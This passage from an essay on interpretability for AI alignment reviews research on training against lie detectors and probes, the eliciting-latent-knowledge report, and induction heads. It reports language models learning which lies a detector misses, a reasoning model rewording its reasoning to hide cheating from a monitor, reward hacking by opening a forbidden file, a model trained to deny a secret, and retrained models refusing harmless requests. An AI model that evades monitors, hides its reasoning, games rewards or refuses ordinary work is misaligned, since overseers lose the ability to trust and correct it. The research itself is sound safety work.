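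Nanda doubted that any tool would keep working once it was used in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same objection more bluntly in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022): "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalizing detected bad thoughts selects partly for models with fewer bad thoughts and partly for models whose bad thoughts are harder to detect. The penalty may still work if the first effect is stronger. That depends on the cost $c$, and researchers can at least measure the relative strength of the two effects in small models.

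Others in Nanda's discussion group replied that the tool would not need to withstand a skilled deceiver, because gradient descent can produce one only by first producing a clumsy one, which the tool would catch. The penalty would then steer training away from deception before the model became good at it. This argument assumes that the tool catches nearly all early deception. If it misses some, training can reinforce the kind it misses, and the model may become skilled at evading the tool without ever being caught.

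### What happened when researchers tried it?

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer conceals that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. Using 5% of the data, they trained a lie detector on the activations of a small Meta Llama model, then used the detector to help label the rest. The labels imitated people who prefer a lie to the truth unless they are told it is a lie, so an undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1.

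If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector can expect

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

Lying has a higher expected reward than telling the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. In the experiment, however, models trained with reinforcement learning lied in over 85% of their answers even when the detector caught well over half of the lies in the dataset. They had learned which lies the detector would miss. When the detector caught more than about 90% of the lies in the dataset, training usually produced honest models. With a detector that caught 95%, for instance, one model lied in 8% of its answers.

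Two other training choices affected how often models lied. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers, rather than trying out their own, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors, probably because they had little chance to learn which lies worked. Strongly penalising a model for moving far from an honest starting point brought lying close to zero with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. Cundy and Gleave were unsure whether this would work for much larger models. Detectors improve with scale, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, and companies now tend to use weaker penalties when they train reasoning models.

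Both sides of the 2022 disagreement can find support in this experiment. A good detector steered training towards honesty, as Nanda's critics had hoped, but models trained with a mediocre one learned to evade it, as he and Yudkowsky had feared. However, the detector always read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained. The models learned to lie in words that the detector rated as honest, so the experiment does not show whether they could also have learned to hide lies in their own activations.

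Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had come closer to penalising thoughts in March 2025. They took a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and used a second language model as a monitor to penalise reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. Cundy and Gleave recount that the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. The model could go on cheating without stating its plan. Yudkowsky had predicted this outcome, although the monitor here read text rather than activations. Leaving something out of written reasoning may be easier for a model than leaving it out of its computation.

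Researchers have also added the score from a probe on a model's own activations to the training loss. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used a probe's score as the only signal for making models less harmful or more honest, and added a penalty for drifting from the original model. When they kept the probe fixed, the model soon learned to produce activations that the probe rated as harmless while still giving harmful answers. Updating the probe after every training step did make the answers less harmful. One retrained model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish. The same method made a Qwen reasoning model more honest on a test that compares what it says under pressure with what it otherwise says it believes.

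Afterwards, a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. Libon and colleagues took this as evidence against a rule that developers should never train on interpretability tools. Wehner and Fritz (2025) had already reported a similar result for toxic language in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. Retraining the probes after training recovered most of their accuracy, and using several different probes at once added little.

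Whether the original probe stays accurate depends on how training uses it. Fel and colleagues compared two training methods on a number puzzle that a model could solve honestly or by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in all of them within ten updates. The first method worked back through the probe and adjusted the model's activations to lower the probe's score. The second used the score only to grade the finished attempt. Both nearly eliminated the cheating, and by the end the model solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. But the original probe's accuracy on held-out attempts fell from 98% to 57% under the first method, not much better than guessing, while it stayed at 87% to 90% under the second.

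This fits Nanda's reason for trusting a final audit, which was that training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts. The probe stopped working under the first method, which provides that feedback, but largely kept working under the second, which doesn't. Nanda's premise therefore seems roughly right for these models, but a probe can still fail without such feedback, as the one Taufeeque and colleagues tested did.

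A model trained with the second method can still Goodhart the score by changing its answers. Fel and colleagues also used a harmfulness score from a frozen copy of a model as the entire reward, and this reduced harmful answers more than the method of Libon and colleagues did. But the retrained models refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests, and with longer training their answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals. Such answers get a good score from a harmfulness probe even though they are useless to the person who asked.

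In the puzzle experiment, a new probe reached 97% to 98% accuracy where the old one had failed. The researchers could train it because they knew which attempts had opened the file. Developers who suspect deceptive alignment would have no such labels, so a new probe would be hardest to train in the case that worries them most. Frequent retraining may also cause problems. In a tiny artificial network, Fel and colleagues found that repeatedly removing an unwanted concept could lead the network to store it in a form that simple probes cannot read, although a more complex probe still could.

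For ordinary faults that people can recognise and label, the 2026 results support Nanda's critics, provided that developers keep updating the probe or use it only to grade finished answers. His doubts about sophisticated deceivers still stand, because none of these experiments involved a model that had come to deceive its developers in pursuit of its own goal. The largest model Fel and colleagues trained had 32 billion parameters, and they call it an open question whether their results hold for the largest models.

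### Intervening early

In Nanda's entry on intervening in training, developers would read a model's internals while it is still learning and respond to misalignment before the model is capable of deceptive alignment, disguising its thoughts, or gradient hacking, in which a model influences how training changes it. They might respond by changing the training data, without putting the interpretability tool in the loss. This doesn't fully protect the tool's reliability, because if developers keep making changes until it stops finding anything, they are still selecting for models that pass it, though more slowly than gradient descent would.

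To intervene early, developers need to recognise a trait in a half-trained model. Some evidence on this comes from persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted such directions at successive points in the training of two open language models, and found that the traits emerge early. Directions taken from early checkpoints could generally still steer the finished chatbots. The direction for "evil" was the least stable. In one of the two models, versions of it taken before the model had been trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chatbot. Developers would therefore have to find some of these directions again as training continued.

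Persona vectors also let developers intervene in training without penalising anything. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. If the training data reward sycophancy and the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, reducing the loss requires less change to the weights in that direction. The loss also doesn't include a detector's score, so training doesn't reward the model for evading a detector.

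Preventative steering works only partly. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or made-up facts. Without steering, the traits rose from 4–34% to 89–100% on their measure. The strongest steering held sycophancy to 28% in one model but only to 76% in another, and made-up facts stayed at 70% or more in all three. In the OLMo 3 experiment, preventative steering also reduced sycophancy less than the best penalty.

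Steering also changed behaviour that nobody had targeted. Training on made-up facts had left the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, and steering against made-up facts reversed most of this. In one model, the success rate of a standard set of attacks fell from 72% to 4%. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, and in one model it raised the attacks' success rate from 8% to 12%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be noise. The models' general knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the effects on safety.

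## How did the eliciting latent knowledge report use interpretability?

The probes and lie detectors that researchers have used in training learned from examples people could label. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what developers could do when people can't supply the labels because the model understands what is happening and they don't. They wanted a training method that would make a model answer honestly regardless of how it thinks. People can't tell from the model's answers alone whether it is honest, so many of their proposals depend on how the model computes those answers.

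### Two reporters in the vault

The report's example is a vault full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate. They train a predictor to forecast what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate some of the forecasts, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for the actions whose forecast gets the best rating from this model.

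This search doesn't distinguish between keeping the diamond and making it look as if the diamond is there. It might choose actions that swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. But to forecast the footage correctly, the predictor would have to represent the swap somehow. If the owners could ask whether the diamond was still there and get an honest "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited themselves to mundane questions like this one, which people can understand without first settling what they value or what counts as a lie.

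The owners could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this was sensible, but a capable enough system might defeat the new cameras too, and they didn't want people to depend on winning an arms race against their own AI.

The owners get answers by adding a reporter, a second output that shares most of the predictor's computation. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does things people can't follow.

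To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Given the values of some variables, it yields probabilities for the rest. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The honest reporter, or direct translator, finds the points that the diamond occupies and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator ignores these variables and uses the forecast footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

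If $z$ is the predictor's internal state, $v(z)$ the footage it forecasts, $a$ the actions and $q$ the question, the two reporters compute

$$R_{\text{direct}} = T(q, z) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{human}} = H(q, v(z), a)$$

$T$ translates the predictor's variables into human terms, and $H$ is the conclusion a person would reach. The training labels come from people who watched the footage, so they are also $H$. The human simulator matches every label, while the direct translator matches only those that people got right, so a single mistaken label favours the human simulator. If every label is correct, the two give identical answers on the training data, and the data doesn't determine which one training will produce.

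### How the builder and the breaker test an idea

Christiano and colleagues developed their proposals through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible predictor for which the method might fail. The builder then says what an honest reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that training might produce instead. If the builder can't show that the breaker's story is implausible or inconsistent, the method fails and the builder needs another.

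The breaker's story can be unlikely. Real networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but a network could reason this way about some things, and a method that works for every network must work for that one. But the dishonest answer must be clearly wrong, and the model must understand the question and know the right answer. This rule avoided disputes about what knowledge is. If the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because it expects a thief to leave a convincing fake, there is little doubt that it knows the diamond is gone.

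They chose such a strict standard because they feared that a method that worked for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone had time to find another. They could also try many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. However, the game can reject a method that would have worked on every model anyone actually builds. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible.

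The first few rounds were about better training data. The builder might have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching, then use the operator's labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observers don't check. The observers conclude that nobody tampered with the camera, so a reporter that imitates them gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, matches every label and still misses tampering that relies on physics no person knows.

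The builder suggested that AI assistants could teach people the physics. The breaker replied that training might discover facts much more efficiently than anyone can explain them, so teaching people everything the vault's AI knows could take far more resources than training that AI did. The builder then suggested that people adopt whatever model of the world gives the best forecasts. But that model might have no variable for diamonds, and then people using it could label only the footage.

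### Penalties on how the reporter computes its answers

Since better data did not solve the problem, Christiano and colleagues tried to make training produce the direct translator by penalizing reporters for something other than their answers. They added a penalty $R$ to the loss and considered several versions of it. If the labels contain no errors, the rest of the loss is the same for the direct translator and the human simulator, so training should produce whichever has the smaller penalty. Most versions of the penalty use the model's internals but don't require anyone to understand them.

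A simple choice is to penalise complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only has to specify where the predictor stores the relevant information. This works if the predictor is small. To show how the penalty could fail, Christiano and colleagues used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while the people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. To say where an object is, the direct translator must contain its exact pattern of cells. As objects get larger, these patterns grow in proportion, but the description of how people think about objects grows more slowly, so at some size the human simulator becomes simpler than the direct translator.

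Penalizing computation time might favor an honest reporter over a human simulator. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so an honest reporter may be able to look up the answer, while a human simulator must reason through everything a person would infer. But looking up an answer can also be slow, because if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, almost any question might involve a great many of them, whereas a person's model stays the same size. Training could include cases that are very hard for a person to reason about, which would slow the human simulator down. The hardest cases, such as an encrypted message, might also be too hard for the honest reporter, and then they would give it no advantage. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for this penalty than for the one on complexity, because they couldn't rule out that a clever choice of cases would make the honest reporter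 much faster than the human simulator.

**Downstream variables.** The predictor produces its forecast of the footage last, and it is suspicious if a reporter needs the footage to say where the diamond is. Developers could therefore charge the reporter for all the computation that goes into the values it reads, as well as for its own:

$$R = C_{\text{predictor}}(\text{values read}) + C_{\text{reporter}}$$

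Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond, and leaves, and the screen later rips. An honest reporter can answer whether the diamond is still there as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor predicts the rip, because the rip determines what people will believe.

The breaker's counterexample was a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the reporter may learn it.

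Developers could penalise a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. This would penalise the human simulator more than a direct translator, which is specific to one predictor. If a direct translator checks whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, it will produce gibberish when connected to a predictor that uses those variables for something else. The human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way.

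The logarithm measures how much information the reporter gives about its predictor. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the predictor, and only eight predictors give sensible answers with a certain reporter. Given the reporter, it takes only three more bits to identify the predictor, so the reporter saves 997 bits. An honest reporter may be complicated, but the information in it also helps to describe the predictor, which could make the pair simpler overall.

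A dishonest reporter can get the same credit by memorising a description of its predictor. Before each answer, it quickly checks that it is connected to that predictor, and outputs nonsense if it isn't. Memorising the description is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, and even an enormous predictor can have a simple description. A simulation of physics, for example, applies the same few laws to every atom.

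The human simulator handles each case separately, so its answers might be inconsistent across many cases. Christiano and colleagues gave an example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, which it has a 1% chance of doing. Some of the vault's possible plans repeatedly access one location in the camera's memory. This can corrupt neighbouring memory, so the predictor gives such plans a 49% chance of making the camera show a safe diamond regardless. People see nothing special in these plans and put the chance of tampering at 1%. By the predictor's estimate, the diamond will therefore look safe in about 50% of these cases, but people would expect 2%.

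The human simulator receives footage in which the diamond looks safe half the time and has to explain it as a person would. A person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator divides the cases evenly between them:

| Reporter | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
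| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

In the human simulator's answers, tampering and defence almost never occur together, because either one is enough to explain the footage. There is no reason to expect this pattern in real events, so developers could penalise it.

The breaker replied that a dishonest reporter could look for such patterns and adjust its answers to remove them. The reporter would need to identify where people are wrong about what the camera will show, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the person's model might find the worst errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. One reader doubted this, since the small model would presumably miss most of what a predictor a trillion times larger than the person's model captures. The reply was that the most suspicious patterns come from the largest errors, which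 the small model would probably find too. Christiano and colleagues had called their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and this seems right. The breaker showed that cheating might take little computation, but didn't produce a cheat that would beat every possible check.

### Reading the answer directly

Christiano and colleagues thought interpretability would make the reporter unnecessary in simple cases. If researchers found a neuron that represented whether the diamond was in the room, they could look at the neuron instead of asking the reporter. They would have to make sure the neuron didn't represent "a person thinks the diamond is in the room", but they might be able to rule that out from its connections to other neurons.

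The difficult cases arise when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals. An interpretation may then be more complex than the model, and a reporter or an interpretability tool could invent the structure that researchers were looking for. To choose between interpretations, researchers would need to check whether they are consistent and which is most likely to be an invention. The builder had been trying to turn these same checks into penalties. If researchers could fully define the checks, they could use them to train a reporter or to automate interpretability. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the two approaches are very closely related.

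So interpretability doesn't avoid the problem as fully as it first appears to. Researchers can't test such a neuron as easily as they tested the curve detectors, because the diamond's location and people's beliefs about it differ only in cases that people get wrong.

Christiano and colleagues were still optimistic that people could recognise the right interpretation if they saw it. They compared the situation to aliens giving us the code that runs our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but people who were given it might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to chairs and people. The true correspondence might be obvious once they found it. But the builder found it difficult to say in advance how anyone would recognise it.

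Christiano and colleagues' favourite idea was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to probably still be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers might follow this pattern because the predictor has one neuron for each of these facts and a large weight connecting them. The human simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find consistent. If researchers could trace the reason, they could reward reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor. Tracing such reasons is close to the aim of mechanistic interpretability, but Christiano and colleagues admitted they had no good answer to what a "reason" is.

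### Rewarding a model that is easy to read

In the online discussion of the report, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy suggested changing the predictor instead, because the obstacle in many of the counterexamples was that its concepts were alien to people. Developers could add a term to the predictor's loss that rewards it for being easy for people to study through "digital neuroscience". A model with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score better than one whose neurons match no familiar concept. Developers could then train the predictor as much as they liked while keeping its concepts human.

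Cotra objected that this would make the predictor uncompetitive. The best way to make forecasts might be incomprehensible to humans, in which case a developer who insisted on human concepts would get worse forecasts and lose to a rival who didn't. She allowed that it might work in practice if performance fell only slightly and companies coordinated to avoid the more dangerous approach. But the Alignment Research Center wanted a solution that didn't depend on those conditions.

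Another reader asked why the same objection didn't rule out all the penalties on the reporter, since they also push training away from whatever is fastest and simplest. The reply was that the reporter adds little to the compute needed for training. If training the reporter takes 10% as much compute as training the predictor, a penalty that doubles the reporter's share raises it to only 20%. By contrast, forcing the predictor to use human concepts could prevent it from reasoning efficiently at all.

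Christiano questioned how developers would measure whether a model is easy to read. If they rewarded a model for having interesting neurons, it would develop neurons that looked interesting but did nothing. They would want to reward only neurons that matter to the computation, but nobody had a definition that would achieve this. He thought Karnofsky's proposal might work if the digital neuroscientists were good enough. But its success would depend mostly on progress in interpretability, and the proposal included no method for making that progress. If the plan was to rely on the neuroscientists to find one, the counterexample would be that "they don't think of anything clever".

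Cotra's objection depends on how much performance a model would lose by being readable, which researchers can measure. Christiano's would apply even if it lost none, because developers would still need a score that a model can't raise by only appearing readable. This is the same Goodharting problem that a lie detector has, applied to how readable a model seems.

### What 197 proposals achieved

In January and February 2022 the Center offered prizes for new ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 proposals received honorable mentions worth $1,000 each, which brought the total to $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal generally had to survive the counterexamples that the Center had already listed. It didn't have to solve the problem, and the Center described a further counterexample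 to each winning family:

| Strategy | Why it might favour honesty | How a dishonest reporter could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | True answers carry useful information. | It hides a code in its answers to questions that people can't check. |
| Require similar answers for similar states of the predictor | Honest answers should change gradually when the world does. | The predictor may store facts as sentences, in which adding "not" changes everything. |
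| Penalise reading many of the predictor's activations | The truth may need fewer activations than the footage does. | Sometimes even fewer are enough to show what people will believe. |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The reporter can no longer work out what people will see. | The best compression may keep only what a person would conclude. |
| Change the predictor's state through the reporter, and check what follows | Changing a real variable should have sensible effects. | It treats the change as a signal, and imagines what a person would say in that situation. |
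| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Updating an honest reporter may be easier than replacing it. | The predictor may adopt a new way of thinking, for which simulating a person is easier. |

The most popular winning strategy was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI, and Karnofsky was among those who won a prize for it. In one version, the other AI tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Allowing only a few possible answers easily prevents simple cheats, such as passing information through the choice of words. But the reporter could still encode information in its answers about facts that the footage leaves open. The Center's extreme example was the far side of the moon, where the reporter could say anything was happening without contradicting its other answers. Developers could avoid questions about the moon,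 but whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many facts about the vault itself equally open.

An appealing example supported the strategy of requiring gradual changes. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth. Developers could penalise this jump if they knew that the world was nearly the same in the last two attempts. But they would have to judge this from the predictor's activations, and a small difference in activations can correspond to a large difference in the world.

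Other proposals earned only honorable mentions. Some would have rewarded a reporter whose answers changed when the predictor's state changed but the footage didn't, but a human simulator could pass by choosing at random among the stories that fit the footage. Others looked for signs that a reporter contained a model of human reasoning, but the reporter could contain this model in a form so scrambled that extracting it would be harder than training a new one. This second counterexample is a problem for interpretability in general because it allows for a network whose behaviour has a simple explanation that nobody can find from its weights, though it doesn't show that training would produce such a network.

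The Center was pleased with the number and quality of the entries but found that most explored approaches it had already considered. One reader of the results asked whether anybody had proposed training several reporters and then examining them to find the honest one. The organisers replied that they would more or less consider the problem solved if a person could do this, but they needed to know how the person would tell which reporter was honest. A second reader pointed out that any reliable test could also be used as a penalty in training. A third preferred to choose between the reporters after training, for much the same reason that Nanda preferred to audit finished models.

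### Using the length of an explanation

Tao Lin's addition to Nanda's longlist, in March 2022, connected the problem to interpretability most directly. It proposed that developers use interpretability to find the shortest explanation they could of a model's behaviour, then use the explanation's length as a training loss. A full explanation of a human simulator would have to include how people reason, so it should be long. Researchers reading the explanation might also notice the simulated person in it.

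Lin's idea is a version of the complexity penalty, and it fails on the Game of Life example for the same reason. Suppose it takes a billion words to explain how people reason. If an honest reporter's translation takes a million words to explain, the penalty favours the honest reporter. If the predictor's concepts are so alien that the translation takes ten billion, the penalty favours the human simulator. The penalty might work better against scrambled reporters, because a tool that failed to find their simple explanation would produce a long one, and the penalty would be large. But the penalty also requires a tool that can explain a whole model, and the tool has to run throughout training. Christiano's reply to Karnofsky applies here too, because building that tool would be most of the work.

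Christiano and colleagues had suggested something similar in their discussion of reasons. They proposed preferring reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation, which is narrower than explaining everything the reporter does. An honest reporter might have a complicated translation but a simple reason for being consistent, so their proposal could work in the case where Lin's fails.

### Later attempts

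In November 2022, Christiano returned to examining the reasons behind a prediction with mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would look for an explanation of why the footage shows a diamond in cases they trust, rather than for the predictor's concept of a diamond. The explanation would be, roughly, that there is a diamond in front of the camera. When the system proposes a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast footage. If the footage would show a diamond because of a picture on a screen, the old explanation no longer applies, and they would reject the plan.

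This approach avoids some of the report's counterexamples because it has no reporter that could simulate a person. It requires a tool that can find explanations and apply them to new cases, but people don't need to understand the explanations. Developers still need a precise account of what an explanation is, which Christiano and colleagues lacked in 2021. The developers must also distinguish tampering from harmless changes. If the owners replace the lamp in the vault, the footage has a slightly different cause, and a detector that rejects every unfamiliar cause would reject most useful plans.

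Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in December 2022, was an experiment with real language models. It looks for a model's knowledge without using any labels. The researchers turn each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and record the model's activations on both. They then train a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

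where $x^+$ and $x^-$ are the activations for the two statements. The first term requires the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to one. The second prevents the probe from giving both a probability of one half. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

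The result showed that a model's activations can contain a better answer than the one it gives, and that researchers can sometimes find it without knowing which answers are right. But one of the penalties in the 2021 report also relied on consistency, and the breaker's objection applies even more strongly to this simpler version. A person who believes "yes" does not believe "no", so the beliefs of a simulated person satisfy the formula perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind later showed that many other properties satisfy it too. When they added a fictional character's opinion to the texts, the probe could learn to predict the opinion instead of the truth.

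Recent experiments have used models with planted secrets. In 2025 Cywiński and colleagues trained a model to act as if it knew that the user was a woman, and to deny knowing this when asked. This is a small version of the vault problem, since the model uses a fact that it doesn't report. Anthropic's hidden-objective audit had a similar design. These experiments have a clear advantage over the builder's game, because researchers can measure how often a method finds the secret. But they can do so only because they chose the secret, and it is always something people can understand, whereas the breaker's cases depend on a predictor that knows things people couldn't check, in concepts they don't have.

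Activation oracles, language models that Anthropic trained to answer questions about activations, are the closest thing yet to the reporter described in the 2021 report. The developers train an oracle on questions whose answers they know and hope that it generalises to others. Christiano and colleagues tried this method first and rejected it, so uncovering planted misalignment is not enough to meet their standard. An oracle could have learned to say what a person would conclude from the available evidence, and if people can understand the secret, that might also be the right answer.

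Other standards are also reasonable. Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to harder ones, and that the breaker's predictor would never arise in practice. For developers who had to act without a solution, they suggested training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A person who saw the footage would think the diamond was safe, so a reporter that reports tampering is probably not just simulating a person. Developers could do the same with activation oracles, but this would protect them only if at least one oracle was honest about the case in question.

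## Can interpretability test theories of alignment?

Most of the uses described so far apply interpretability to a particular model, to audit it, train it or extract knowledge from it. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* also includes proposals to use interpretability to learn how neural networks work in general, which would help researchers make better decisions in the rest of alignment research.

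The broadest version is the force-multiplier argument, which Nanda's discussion group ranked first. Researchers who study misaligned answers often see only the answers, and the same answer can have several causes. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user who gets a sum wrong. It may be unable to do the sum, or it may have worked out the right answer and agreed anyway. More training in arithmetic would help only in the first case. A researcher who can check whether the right answer is in the activations will waste less time on the wrong remedy.

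The list's entries on threat models, better prediction and sudden changes are narrower versions of the same idea. Nanda hoped evidence from interpretability would persuade sceptics too, but the evidence would have to be good.

### What should researchers expect to find?

Several theories of alignment make claims about what happens inside a model. In 2019 Hubinger and four co-authors argued that training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which they called mesa-optimisation. The argument for deceptive alignment adds that this goal is the wrong one and that the model knows it is in training. Each part of this argument suggests something that researchers could look for:

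| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned to search. | Researchers find plans in the activations, and changing a plan changes what the model does. | A simpler rule, such as copying what came next last time, explains the behaviour. |
| The model has a goal other than the training goal. | Changing one representation redirects the model's behaviour in many unrelated situations. | The behaviour consists of separate habits, which researchers can switch off one at a time. |
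| The model knows when it is in training, and acts on this. | The model behaves differently when researchers suppress this knowledge. | Its behaviour stays the same, and a separate check confirms that the suppression worked. |

All three predictions are about what training can produce, so one clear example is enough to show that the predicted property is possible. Failing to find it in one model is much weaker evidence against the prediction, because another model might have it. A negative result is most informative when researchers can also explain what the model does instead.

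Safety researchers had worried that in-context learning might be mesa-optimisation, since a model that improves at a task as it reads, without any change to its weights, could be running a learning algorithm of its own. Olsson and colleagues found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models seemed to come from induction heads. They saw no evidence of mesa-optimisers. This is good evidence that those small models didn't need mesa-optimisation to learn in context, but weak evidence about large models.

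Anthropic showed, by steering a Claude Sonnet model, that models also represent something close to "I am being tested". Deceptive alignment requires such a representation, but a model can recognise a test without having a goal of its own to protect.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Nanda's example of better prediction was how induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats (a nat is a unit of log probability). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there until training ended. This means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The final value was about the same in a two-layer model as in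 one with 13 billion parameters.

The researchers also showed the models repeated strings of random tokens and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that should come next. Heads that attended strongly to that token appeared in the same window of training. The change was large enough to cause a bump in the loss curve. The arrival of most abilities, such as arithmetic, doesn't show up in the curve because it averages over so many tokens.

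The predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became much better at completing the surname "Dursley", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues thought such sudden changes, which they called phase changes, mattered for safety because dangerous behaviour might also emerge abruptly, leaving people little time to prepare. Segerie did not think interpretability deserved credit for this warning. Researchers already measure loss throughout training and can test copying by giving a model random tokens to repeat. These black-box methods were enough to find the sudden change. Interpretability research also showed that induction heads formed at the same time, but Segerie didn't see how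 this helped anyone extrapolate to future systems. He thought researchers generally used interpretability to explain phenomena they had already found by other means, and he asked for counterexamples.

He is right about the discovery, since both the bump and the jump in in-context learning are measurements of a model's outputs. But knowing the mechanism let Olsson and colleagues predict what would happen in models that behaved differently. An attention head decides where to read by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the preceding token, and an ordinary transformer needs an extra layer to put it there. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key $k_j$ with the one before it:

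$$k_j' = m\,k_j + (1-m)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the mixture $m$, a value between 0 and 1, during training. If induction heads are responsible for the jump, a one-layer model with this change should show it, and deeper models might show it earlier. Both happened, although ordinary one-layer models never show the jump. Researchers would not have thought of this experiment from the loss curve alone. It is a small counterexample to Segerie's complaint, since the prediction came before the result. But the prediction concerned a modification that the researchers had designed, not what the next, larger model would be able to do.

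The evidence from large models is also weaker than the matching curves suggest. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes could easily seem to coincide. They also couldn't rule out that a model first learns to combine its layers at this point, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. And they didn't remove the heads from the large models to see how much in-context learning remained.

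Later studies came closer to explaining the timing. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held chosen activations fixed throughout training to see how this affected the rest of the circuit. They identified three subcircuits that interact to produce an induction head, and used them to explain why the timing of the phase change depends on the data. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified both the task and the transformer until they could analyse the training mathematically. They proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional space, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length makes it take about four times as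 long.

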